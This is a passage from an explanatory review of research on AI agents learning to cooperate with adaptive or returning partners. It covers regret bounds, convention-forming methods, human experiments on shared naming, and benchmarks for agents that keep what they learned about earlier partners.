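Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) explain in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* why this condition is hard to meet when both sides are learning. Each player's strategy depends on its beliefs about the other, so neither can choose its initial beliefs independently. They then ask whether an agent without such beliefs could learn from experience to cooperate with any adaptive partner.

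### Mistakes that can't be undone

To answer this, they need a way to measure how much an agent loses by not knowing its partner. Let $V(\pi,p)$ be the average payoff per round when the ego agent follows policy $\pi$ with partner $p$ in a game that never ends. Let $E$ be a set of simple alternatives, such as "always pull lever three". The agent's *adaptive regret* is

$$\mathrm{AR}(\pi,p) = \max_{e \in E} V(e,p) - V(\pi,p)$$

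This compares what the agent earned with what it would have earned by following the best alternative from the start, allowing for how the partner would have reacted. The more common measure, *external regret*, assumes that the partner would have made the same moves anyway. Suppose the two copying agents start on levers one and two and swap for fifty rounds. If the first agent had always pulled lever one, it would have matched its partner's actual moves in 25 rounds. But its partner would have reacted by joining it on lever one in the second round, and they would have matched 49 times.

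Some partners make adaptive regret unavoidable. Loftin and Oliehoek give an example with these payoffs:

| | Partner goes left | Partner goes right | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego agent goes left | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ego agent goes right | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner goes left as long as the ego agent does, but plays safe forever if the ego agent ever goes right. Another follows the same rule with left and right swapped. Game theorists call such policies *grim triggers*. The ego agent has to make its first move before it can tell which partner it has, and if it chooses wrong, it loses 1 point in every later round. The best it can do is choose a side at random and stay there, which earns an average of 1.5 points per round with either partner, a regret of 0.5. Practice can't reduce this regret if the two partners are equally common.

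Loftin and Oliehoek point out that an agent might reasonably retreat to a safe strategy when its partner doesn't behave as expected, so a partner who never forgives a mistake may be less unrealistic in a cooperative game than it seems. Their main result also holds for partners who forgive every mistake.

### Partners who forgive but take their time

Some existing algorithms can guarantee no adaptive regret if the partner is *flexible*. A partner is flexible if, whatever happened earlier, the average payoff from following any alternative $e$ for $s$ rounds approaches a long-run value $\mu_e$, with an expected difference of at most $c\,s^{-r}$ for fixed $c$ and $r > ¼$. The agent can therefore try each alternative for long enough, compare the results and choose the best. The partner who copies the last pull is flexible, because after the agent's first round on a lever, each further round on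 it shows what that lever is worth.

Many partners who learn are inflexible. In *fictitious play*, a standard model of learning, a player chooses the best response to the mix of actions its partner has used so far. Suppose the ego agent has pulled lever one 100 times and now wants to try lever two. A partner using fictitious play stays on lever one until the ego agent has pulled lever two more than 100 times. The ego agent therefore scores nothing in a trial of 50 rounds, although it would eventually score a point in every round if it stayed on lever two. After 1,000 pulls of lever one, the trial would have to last ten times as long.

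Loftin and Oliehoek therefore introduce a weaker condition. A partner is *open-ended* if each alternative has the same long-run average whatever has happened before:

$$V(e,p \mid h) = \mu_e \quad \text{for every history } h$$

Fictitious play satisfies this in fully cooperative games when the alternatives are fixed actions, because the partner eventually adapts to the action the ego agent keeps choosing. The ego agent can therefore recover from any mistake by choosing one lever and staying with it, but there is no upper limit on how long recovery will take.

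Their Theorem 4.7 shows that this isn't enough. For any number of levers $N$ from three upwards, any learning algorithm and any $\delta$ between 0 and $(N-2)/N$, there is an open-ended partner with whom the algorithm's regret is at least

$$\frac12\left(\frac{N-2}{N}-\delta\right)^2$$

Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ can be as small as one likes. As $\delta$ approaches zero, the bound approaches 0.06 for three levers, 0.18 for five and 0.32 for ten. As the number of levers grows, the bound approaches 0.5, half the largest possible payoff.

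### Why the agent can't wait long enough

The proof designs the partner after the ego agent's algorithm is known. The first case has ten levers and an algorithm that always settles on one of them eventually. The partner pulls levers at random until the agent has almost certainly settled. At least one lever must have no more than a 10% chance of being the one the agent settles on. From then on, the partner pulls that lever whenever the agent pulled it in the previous round, and otherwise keeps pulling at random. Always pulling that lever would have earned the agent 1 point a round, but the agent has usually settled on another and earns 0.1 on average. Its regret is therefore at least 0.8 points a round, ignoring terms that can be made arbitrarily small.

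An agent that never stops exploring avoids this trap, but another partner can exploit its switching. This partner predicts how long the agent will stay on its current lever, pulls levers at random for at least that long, and then matches the agent if it is still there. Each time the agent switches, the partner makes a new, more cautious prediction, so the agent almost never stays long enough for the matching to start. Staying on any lever would have earned the agent 1 point a round, so its regret is about 0.9.

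The agent could also decide at random whether to settle. If it keeps exploring forever with probability $\gamma$, its regret is at least $0.8-\gamma$ with the first kind of partner and at least $0.9\gamma$ with the second. Whatever $\gamma$ is, the larger of these is at least about 0.38. The theorem uses a simpler formula, which gives a weaker bound of 0.32.

### How much of this applies to real partners?

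The theorem constructs a different partner to defeat each algorithm, using complete knowledge of how that algorithm behaves. In a game with a shared reward, such a partner also ruins its own score. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest ruling these partners out by assuming that a partner adapts only when it has a reason to. For example, its strategy might have to be the simplest best response to what it believes about the ego agent. A partner who was certain that the ego agent would always go left would then not use a grim trigger, because always going left is simpler and scores just as well. Loftin and Oliehoek leave finding an algorithm with guarantees under such assumptions to future work.

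The proof also relies on an infinite game, in which the partner can always require a longer commitment. In a game of fifty rounds, a partner who requires sixty rounds of commitment is no different from one who pulls levers at random, and the agent loses nothing by failing to learn the partner's rule. But a partner who joins the ego agent after twenty rounds on the same lever is worth waiting for, and an agent that gives up after ten will never learn that the partner would have joined.

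When an algorithm decides at random whether to settle, the partner's strategy may not be computable, because a program trying to predict the agent's next change might never finish. It is still unknown whether a computable algorithm could avoid regret with every computable open-ended partner.

Meta-learning aims to do well on average over a distribution of partners, so a theorem about the worst partner for each algorithm doesn't rule out success. The distribution can include partners who react during play, as it did in MeLIBA's experiments. If half of the partners in the five-lever game are stubborn and half copy, the ego agent should stay where it is for one round after a miss. A copying partner will join it, and a partner who stays put must be stubborn, so the ego agent can then move to that partner's lever. This earns an average of 48.8 points, more than tossing a coin.

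That solution works for the two kinds of partner in training, but two agents that had both learned it would again fail to coordinate. After a miss, both would stay, conclude that the other was stubborn, and then move. Adding this agent to the training partners would produce a new agent that might also fail with a copy of itself. Covering the ways partners adapt is therefore harder than adding a few adaptive partners to the pool, particularly if the partners' designers are doing the same.

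### Training with partners who can follow

Since at least 2014, ad hoc teamwork researchers have modelled teammates who change their behaviour (*The Collaboration Gap* cites examples). In *ConventionPlay* (October 2026), Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin tested what happens when training includes partners with different abilities to adapt. They compare the problem to that of a new chef in a kitchen. The chef can fit in with how the others work or propose a better arrangement, but the second option depends on the others' skills.

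The method first trains a set of self-play agents and groups those that score similarly with the same partners, treating each group as one convention. It then trains a second set of agents, each of which learns to follow several conventions but not all of them. Finally, it trains the ego agent, whose network has a memory, with both sets. The ego agent has to follow a fixed partner's convention, but it can lead a more adaptable partner to the best convention that partner knows.

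Whether leading is worthwhile depends on how many rounds are left. Suppose a pair has settled on a convention that earns 0.6 points a round, and a better one would earn 1. To find out whether its partner can switch, the ego agent has to play its part of the better convention for two rounds, during which the pair scores nothing. With fifty rounds left, this loses 1.2 points if the partner can't switch and gains 18 if it can, so it is worth trying if the partner has more than about a 6% chance of switching. With five rounds left, the pair would gain nothing even if the partner were certain to switch.

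Sriraman and colleagues tested the method in three games. The first is a twenty-round game with eight levers. In the second, two agents have to meet at one of six landmarks, and in the third, two workers build an object by one of five methods. The table compares ConventionPlay with Fictitious Co-Play, using the better of two ways of grouping the conventions in most of these tests. Scores are percentages of each game's reward range. When conventions have different values, a score of 100% is impossible because many partners don't know the best one.

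| Game | Fictitious Co-Play, fixed partners | ConventionPlay, fixed partners | Fictitious Co-Play, adaptive partners | ConventionPlay, adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levers, equal values | 95 | 94 | 66 | 86 |
| Levers, different values | 37 | 37 | 24 | 53 |
| Landmarks, different values | 56 | 61 | 54 | 66 |
| Building, different values | 39 | 45 | 14 | 54 |

In the lever game, the Fictitious Co-Play agent did worse with adaptive partners than with fixed ones, even though adaptive partners can do more. Sriraman and colleagues report a gap of about 20 points between the methods in this game, although they describe the methods as roughly equal when all conventions have the same value. The gap fits the example of the two copying agents, which fail even though no lever is better than another.

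The building game showed another way for two followers to fail, which Sriraman and colleagues call a *co-adaptation deadlock*. Each agent keeps making noncommittal moves while it waits for the other to choose a method. With equal values, an agent trained through several levels of reasoning about its partners scored 88% with fixed partners but only 9% with adaptive ones. Fictitious Co-Play largely avoided the problem in that version, scoring 83%, the same as ConventionPlay.

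ConventionPlay's tendency to lead makes it slightly slower to adapt to a partner that won't follow. When a fixed partner in the lever game stuck to the least valuable lever, most other agents matched it within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay kept trying alternatives for three to six. Every test partner was either fixed or had been trained or programmed to follow, so the experiments don't show what would happen if two agents both tried to lead.

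Other methods try to influence how a partner learns. Sriraman and colleagues compare their method with LOLA (2017), which needs a model of the partner's learning process, and M-FOS (2022), which doesn't. M-FOS instead has to play repeatedly with the same partner and reset what that partner has learned. Beck and colleagues treat a learning partner as a task, which involves similar resets. A designer can reset a simulated partner as often as necessary, but not a person. ConventionPlay doesn't model how its partner learns, and has to find out within a single episode what the partner can do.

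### Learning from how partners treat one another

People who work together have usually worked with others before, so a designer may be able to watch how they adapt. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, study what an agent can learn from such observations. The players may want different things, and neither knows the other's payoffs, so the setting is broader than a game with a shared reward. The paper makes two assumptions about the population the agent will join.

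Its members are *consistent*, meaning that their external regret is small whoever they play with. If $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the actions of the member and its partner in round $t$, and $G$ is the member's payoff, then after $T$ rounds

$$\frac1T \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[G(a,b_t)-G(a_t,b_t)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

with high probability. The members are also *compatible*. Any two of them will probably do about as well together as in some efficient equilibrium, that is, one that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.

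Consistency alone isn't enough. If one lever is worth 2 points and another 1, two consistent players may settle on the 1-point lever, because neither would gain by switching unless the other did too. Compatibility alone isn't enough either, because compatible players who weren't consistent could use grim triggers, which would punish an outsider forever after one mistake. Consistency does rule out a partner who keeps pulling levers at random while the ego agent stays on one lever, because copying the ego agent would have earned that partner far more.

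Even with both assumptions, an agent with no data on the population can't count on success with a member it meets. The members might begin every game with a handshake, using their first few moves to signal their preferences to each other. An outsider doesn't know the code, and when it gives the wrong signal, its partner falls back on a cautious learning rule that may never reveal the partner's preferences. With five actions and a handshake of two rounds, there are 25 possible signals, so an outsider that guesses fails 96% of the time. If it has seen 500 of the 625 possible pairs of signals, it still fails 19% of the time. In the worst case, when the outsider fails, the partner gets none of what it could have expected from a fellow member.

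Watching members play together can remove this obstacle, and the agent doesn't have to learn to imitate them for a whole game. In the *imitate-then-commit* strategy that Loftin and colleagues propose, the agent imitates a member for the first $\tilde T$ rounds, long enough to get through the handshake and start cooperating. It then uses the play so far to choose a strategy for the rest of the game. The partner's best response to this strategy must be at least as good for the partner, on average, as the pair's play so far. Since the partner is consistent, it will either keep cooperating or move to something better for itself.

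In the lever game, this would mean imitating until the pair matches and then staying on that lever. A consistent partner couldn't keep alternating between two levers, because always staying would have earned it twice as much. This partly answers Goyal and Janssen's objection to precedents. The two agents don't need to share a convention about what to do after the match, because the ego agent's commitment gives the partner a reason to stay.

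The saving comes from imitating only the opening. The upper bound on the data needed grows with $N^{2(\tilde T+1)}$, where $N$ is the number of actions. With five actions, this factor is about 390,000 for three rounds of imitation and about $10^{71}$ for all fifty. The bound doesn't predict how much data an agent would need in practice, but it shows how quickly the task grows when behaviour can depend on the whole history. The result also assumes that members of the population reach good cooperation within the first $\tilde T$ rounds. If they normally take longer, the agent has to imitate for longer, and most of the saving disappears.

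*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) applies the same theory to assistants built on language models. Its example is a team leader who spends weeks teaching an assistant to be considerate towards colleagues. The assistant keeps sending curt messages and assigns work unfairly to people who have mentioned personal constraints. The team stops mentioning those constraints, the assistant doesn't ask about them when it hands out critical tasks, and the team leader eventually gives up on the assistant.

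An assistant trained to imitate conversations between colleagues could fail in this way even if it imitated them well. People can behave differently towards an assistant that differs even slightly from what they expect of a human one, and records of people working together may contain no examples of that new behaviour. Çelikok and colleagues argue that imitation, including ordinary fine-tuning on examples, may therefore be the wrong training objective for such assistants. They base this on the mathematical result rather than an experiment with users, and real users may not be consistent in the sense the theory requires.

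## What does a shared history with one partner change?

Standard training draws an anonymous partner, runs an episode and then clears the agent's memory, as Zintgraf and colleagues did with MeLIBA. Real partners often come back, and they remember what worked last time and expect the agent to remember it too.

Forgetting a partner matters more when meetings are short. In the lever game with five levers, an agent that copies a stubborn partner loses only 0.8 points on average, all in the first round. If it forgets the partner between meetings, it loses another 0.8 points each time they meet again. That is less than 2% of the points available in a meeting of fifty rounds, but 40% in a meeting of two. Forgetting also matters more when a convention takes more than one round to build, as a set of shared names does.

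### Old partners on a new task

Shih and colleagues' network keeps a partner's module when the game changes, which helps only if partners keep their conventions. To test whether people do, they recruited 23 pairs to play the arms game online from separate rooms. The players could not talk, but they saw each other's choice after every try.

Each pair had five tries at three contexts. Context A had one good arm, and contexts B and C had two each. The pair then went straight on to a new task with three new contexts. The new A again had one good arm. The new B had two good arms, but not the same two as the old B. The new C had the same two good arms as the old C, arms 2 and 4.

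In the original task, pairs did well on their first try in context A and worse in B and C, where they had to guess which good arm the other would choose. In the new task, their first-try scores were much higher in C than in B, although both contexts had two good arms. Shih and colleagues report these scores in a chart without exact values. They conclude that people carry conventions over to a new task, especially where the good options are unchanged.

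A general rule, such as always pulling the left-hand good arm, would also have worked in the new context B. The lower scores there suggest that players relied more on a particular arm they had already agreed on than on such a rule. Conventions can apply more broadly in conversation. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, a 2025 study, had pairs of people repeatedly describe abstract figures to each other and found that their ways of describing them carried over to figures they had not yet discussed.

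But nobody in the arms study changed partners, so a player who had got used to arm 2 might have pulled it with anyone. The study therefore shows that conventions last, but not that people attach them to a particular partner.

### New partners on an old task

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, kept the task the same and changed the partner. A speaker and a listener sat on opposite sides of a screen, each with the same 12 abstract figures. The speaker described the figures so that the listener could put them in the right order. The pair did this six times, with a different order each time, and then a new listener took over for six more rounds.

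In an earlier, similar experiment, one speaker first described a figure as someone who "looks like they're trying to climb stairs", with one foot well above the other and a diamond on the right. By the sixth round, the speaker said only "stair climber". In the 1992 experiment, some speakers switched to a second listener who knew nothing about the first conversation. These speakers began with 40.7 words per figure and used 8.2 by the sixth round with their first listener. With the new listener, they started at 30.4 words, then shortened their descriptions to 6.7.

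The speakers still remembered the short names, and the figures had not changed, but they used longer descriptions because the new listener did not share the history. Practice helped a little, since their first descriptions for the second listener were about ten words shorter than their first descriptions for the first listener. After that, they used about the same number of words with each listener in each round.

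Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark also varied what the new listener had seen and heard during the first six rounds. They assigned eight groups of three people to each of four conditions.

| New listener during the first six rounds | Words per figure, last round with old listener | Words per figure, first round with new listener |
|---|---|---|
| Sat silently beside the speaker | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| Watched and listened by video from another room | 11.3 | 22.6 |
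| Listened in the same room without seeing the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 |
| Did an unrelated task | 8.2 | 30.4 |

Hearing the names didn't help a listener who couldn't see what they referred to. The silent companion and the video viewer had both seen and heard everything, and the speaker knew it, but speakers relied more on the history they shared with the companion. The first round took 70 seconds with a companion and 128 seconds with a video viewer, a statistically reliable difference, though the difference in words could be due to chance. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark suggest that speakers treat someone who is present as a participant in the conversation, responsible for speaking up if anything is unclear. They can't be as confident that someone in another room was following.

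A shared history also affects listeners. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes a 2003 experiment by Metzing and Brennan in which listeners found a new name for a familiar object harder to understand from the person who had established the old name than from someone with whom they had no such agreement. An agent that forgets a returning partner could therefore do worse than a stranger would, because the partner expects it to keep to what they agreed.

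### When two sets of conventions meet

Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, used a similar task to study what happens when two companies merge. Each "firm" had a manager and an employee, who each had the same 16 photographs of offices. In every round, the manager described eight of the photographs so that the employee could pick them out in the right order. The faster they finished, the more both earned.

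Each firm developed its own shorthand. One pair began with a long description of a picture of three people looking at charts on two computers, and eventually called it "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Woman sitting, smiling" or "Guy hunching".

After 20 rounds, the experimenters merged two firms. One manager kept their own employee, took on an employee from the other firm, and described the pictures to both at once for ten more rounds. Across 11 mergers, the average time fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 in the twentieth, then jumped to 130 in the first round after the merger. It averaged 61 seconds over the last five rounds, compared with 52 over the last five before the merger. Groups that had three members from the start were as fast as pairs, so the larger group size did not cause the delay.

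Even at 130 seconds, the merged firms were much faster than beginners. Some of what people had learned was useful with anyone and some only with their old partner, much like the division between task and partner modules.

The manager's original employee also slowed down, taking 114 seconds in the first round after the merger despite knowing the manager's shorthand. The manager now had to find descriptions that worked for two people with different histories. An agent that keeps separate conventions for each partner has the same problem when it works with two partners at once, because it has to choose one message or action for both.

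People underestimated how much the merger would slow them down. Before the merger, they predicted an average of 69 seconds over the remaining ten rounds, but the actual average was 86, and 33 of the 43 predictions were too optimistic. They also tended to blame each other. Employees who had moved to a new firm rated their old manager's ability 6.7 out of 9 on average and their new manager's 4.8. An agent that estimates its partner's skill could likewise mistake an unfamiliar convention for incompetence.

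### Beliefs about one partner and about everyone

These experiments leave a puzzle. If people start again with each new partner, it is hard to see how a whole community ever comes to share a convention. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, explain this with a model that holds beliefs at two levels. Let $\phi_k$ describe the conventions of partner $k$, and let $\Theta$ describe how conventions are distributed across the community. After observing behaviour $D_k$ from partner $k$, the agent updates both beliefs together:

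$$P(\phi_k,\Theta \mid D_k) \propto P(D_k \mid \phi_k)\,P(\phi_k \mid \Theta)\,P(\Theta)$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a set of conventions explains what this partner did. The second measures how common those conventions would be in a community of type $\Theta$, and the third is the agent's earlier belief about the community. With a stranger, the agent must rely on its beliefs about the community, but its observations of the partner count for more as it gets to know them.

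A small version of the arms game shows how the two levels work. Suppose arms 2 and 4 are both good, and every partner always pulls the same one. The ego agent doesn't know how common each habit is, so it starts as if it had already met two partners of each kind. If $m$ of the next $n$ partners pull arm 2, the probability that another stranger will pull it is

$$\frac{2+m}{4+n}$$

Ana pulls arm 2 in all ten rounds of a meeting. The agent is now certain about Ana, but she is only one person, so its estimate of the probability that the next stranger will pull arm 2 rises only from 0.5 to 0.6. If Ben and Cara also pull arm 2, the estimate reaches 5/7, or about 0.71. Then the agent meets Dev, who pulls arm 4. After one round it can coordinate with Dev, and its estimate for strangers falls to 5/8. When Ana returns, the agent pulls arm 2 immediately.

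An agent that ignores who its partner is would count every pull equally. After ten rounds each with Ana, Ben and Cara, it would put the probability of arm 2 at 32/34, or 94%. Dev would have to pull arm 4 thirty times to bring this back to 50%. An agent that kept separate beliefs about each partner would retain what it learned about Ana, but would still give arm 2 only a 50% chance with its hundredth partner, even if the previous 99 had all pulled it. Hawkins and colleagues call these two approaches *complete pooling* and *no pooling*, and their own model *partial pooling*.

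The model also explains why descriptions get shorter. In one simulation, a speaker can use either of two words for an object and thinks each has a 55% chance of meaning the right thing to the listener. One word alone has a 45% chance of misleading the listener. With both words, the chance that both mislead is only about 20%, and the listener ignores them if they conflict. Using both words is therefore worthwhile at first, but one is enough once the listener has responded correctly a few times.

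### Four people, three partners each

Hawkins and colleagues tested the model with 92 people in 23 groups of four. Each person played with the other three members of their group in turn. Each pair had four abstract figures and went through them four times, swapping the roles of speaker and listener after each round. They communicated by text and learned after each choice whether it was right. A coloured avatar identified the current partner, and the screen announced each change of partner.

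Within a pair, descriptions became roughly 17% shorter with each round. When people changed partners, descriptions became about 54% longer, as in the 1992 experiment. But people's first descriptions to each new partner were about 18% shorter than their first descriptions to the previous partner. Of the three models, only partial pooling predicts all three changes. Complete pooling predicts that descriptions won't get longer when the partner changes, and no pooling predicts that first descriptions will be equally long for every partner.

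People's word choices support the same conclusion. Group members who were not currently paired increasingly used the same words for the same figures, while agreement within current pairs stayed high. In simulations with complete pooling, agreement within pairs fell from 99% to 85% at the first change of partner because speakers kept using their old partner's words, but people showed no such drop.

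The first descriptions may also have become shorter because people got better at describing the figures with practice. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that practice alone wouldn't make members of one group settle on the same words while other groups settled on different ones. The groups were also unusually closed. By the time two people met in the last game, each had played with both of the other's earlier partners. Conventions would probably spread more slowly in a large organisation, where someone's new colleague may have met none of their earlier ones.

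### Does this count against meta-learning?

The usual training procedure doesn't work when partners remember, but the two-level model is still a form of meta-learning. It learns from many partners what to expect of the next one, then adapts quickly to that partner. The method that Finn and colleagues demonstrated on sine waves has the same two levels, with starting weights $\theta$ that correspond to beliefs about the community and adjusted weights $\theta_i'$ that correspond to beliefs about one partner. Hawkins and colleagues describe neural-network versions of their model in these terms, with conventions as the learned starting point and adaptation to a partner as fine-tuning. A single starting point only approximates beliefs about the community, because it doesn't record how much partners vary.

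Finn and colleagues' method discards the adjusted weights $\theta_i'$ after measuring how well they perform. An agent that might meet partner $i$ again could keep them.

A designer could also train an agent to remember by making each training task a series of meetings. Chance would draw a community, some partners from that community, and an order in which the agent meets them. If $k_m$ is the partner at meeting $m$ and $h_{m-1}$ is everything the agent remembers from earlier meetings, training would maximise the total score over all $M$ meetings:

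$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{m=1}^{M} J\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_{m-1},k_m),\, p_{k_m}\big)\Big]$$

With $M=1$, this is the usual objective. With more meetings, an agent can do better by remembering individuals and by learning what members of the community have in common. CooT already does part of this, but its record covers only five episodes, so after five episodes with someone else it would have no record of a returning partner.

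The simulated partners would need memories too. If they forgot everything between meetings, the agent would never learn that breaking an old agreement can confuse someone. Real partners can also decide whether to come back, like the team leader who gave up on an assistant in Çelikok and colleagues' example. The agent's behaviour therefore affects which partners it meets again. A fixed schedule of meetings would leave this out.

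Persistent conventions are therefore an argument against clearing the agent's memory between meetings, not against meta-learning itself. An agent trained on a series of meetings would still have to keep old conventions while learning new ones, recognise returning partners, and work out what they remember.

### Keeping old conventions while learning new ones

When a neural network trains on one task after another, later training can overwrite what it learned earlier. In *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning*, Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2021) measured this problem using partners instead of tasks. In their benchmark, Lifelong Hanabi, a learner trains with one partner at a time, drawn from a pool of more than 100 agents already trained through several kinds of self-play.

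In the main test, the learner trained with a sequence of partners it initially played badly with. Let $a_{i,j}$ be its score with partner $j$ after it has trained with partner $i$. After it has trained with partner $t$, its *forgetting* of an earlier partner $j$ is the difference between its best previous score with that partner and its current one:

$$f_j^t = \max_{l<t} a_{l,j} - a_{t,j}$$

The table shows the average score across partners at the end of training, as a percentage of the maximum 25 points, and the average forgetting in percentage points. The last column shows the average score after a little more training with each partner. Adam and SGD are two standard ways of updating a network's weights.

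| Training method | Average score | Forgetting | Score after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One partner after another, Adam | 39 | 60 | 52 |
| Protecting important weights, Adam | 55 | 28 | 63 |
| Replaying old games, Adam | 44 | 26 | 53 |
| Replaying old games, SGD | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| All partners at once, Adam | 70 | 0 | 77 |

With no protection against forgetting, the learner lost an average of 15 Hanabi points with its earlier partners. The best method for learning in sequence slowed changes to weights that had been important with those partners, but it still scored well below ordinary multi-task training. The learner forgot very little when it replayed old games and trained with SGD, partly because it had learned less in the first place. With SGD, it reached only 50% even when it trained with all the partners at once.

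When the learner started training with a new partner, its scores with partners it had not yet met rose, then fell as training continued. Nekoei and colleagues suggest that it first learned skills that work with many partners, then overfitted to the current one. In the two-level model, what the agent learns about one partner changes its expectations of strangers only slightly, but this learner used the same set of weights for its current partner and for strangers.

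Sequential training still helped with unseen agents overall. One learner that replayed old games improved from about 8 to 16 points with 20 unseen agents trained by various methods, although its score with a copy of itself fell by about 3 points. Training with all the partners at once raised the score with unseen agents to nearly 18.

The benchmark uses partners that never learn, so it tests only whether the ego agent remembers. According to Nekoei and colleagues, early experiments suggested that partners that also learn would be "extremely difficult" for current methods.

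A team can also lose a convention without its score falling. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for teams of agents that learn continually, measures this loss, which it calls *coordination forgetting*. With some training methods, teams' scores held steady while their division of labour gradually shifted, such as who cooked and who served the soup. The shift does no harm if both agents change together, but a partner who returned after a break would still expect to do the old job.

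### Recognising a partner and knowing what it remembers

Old conventions help an agent only if it knows which one to use. In Hawkins and colleagues' experiment, avatars identified each partner, and Shih and colleagues tell their agent who its partner is. A household robot might recognise its partner's face, and an online assistant might identify its partner by account name.

Without such a cue, the agent has to recognise its partner from behaviour, as Barrett and colleagues' football agent did after a few attacks. Recognition can come too late to help. In the lever game, the agent may recognise its partner from the first pull, but that pull also shows which lever to choose next, so recognition adds nothing. Recognition is more useful when one early choice predicts many later ones, as with a partner who always prefers the left-hand option. Memories of the wrong partner can also be harmful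 and may be why Charakorn and colleagues' agent adapted more slowly after a switch in the speaker-listener game.

Even a correctly recognised partner may have changed since the last meeting. Hawkins and colleagues allow for this by giving older observations less weight. In several of their simulations, each new observation reduces the weight of earlier ones by a fifth, so after ten more observations, an observation keeps about 11% of its original weight. This lets the agent adapt to a partner who changes, but it also discounts useful evidence about one who doesn't.

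Haller and Crawford's players can use an earlier match as a precedent only if both remember it. If the ego agent remembers that the pair settled on lever three but its partner has forgotten and picks one of five levers at random, they will match only a fifth of the time, whatever the ego agent does.

In conversation, the agent can try a short name even when it isn't sure the listener remembers it. Suppose a short name takes 8 words and a full description takes 30, roughly as in Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's experiment. If the listener doesn't recognise the short name, the agent has to give the full description as well. When the listener remembers the name with probability $q$, trying it first takes $8+30(1-q)$ words on average, which is fewer than 30 if $q$ is above about 27%. The threshold would be higher if a forgotten name led the listener to make a mistake instead of asking for help.

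*MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark in which an agent built on a language model works with the same simulated user over several sessions. Agents with a memory of the user's preferences completed more tasks and required less effort from the user. A separate study with people found that memory improved their experience too. This is good evidence that remembering a returning partner is useful, but a preference is simpler than a convention, because an agent can learn that someone likes short answers without knowing what that person remembers about the agent.

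Memory doesn't always improve results. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (2026) found that remembering peers changed whom agents asked for advice, but detected no improvement in the accuracy of the agents' answers.

People and language models may also use the same history differently. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs in a game where players repeatedly described abstract figures. All three kinds of pair became more accurate, used shorter descriptions and reused more of their earlier words. Pairs that included a model started out less accurate than pairs of people. Pairs of models soon caught up, but mixed pairs did not.

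A more direct test would have an agent form one convention with a person, form a conflicting one with someone else, and then meet the first person again. Lifelong Hanabi comes close to this, but its partners don't remember the agent, so they can't be confused if it has forgotten them.
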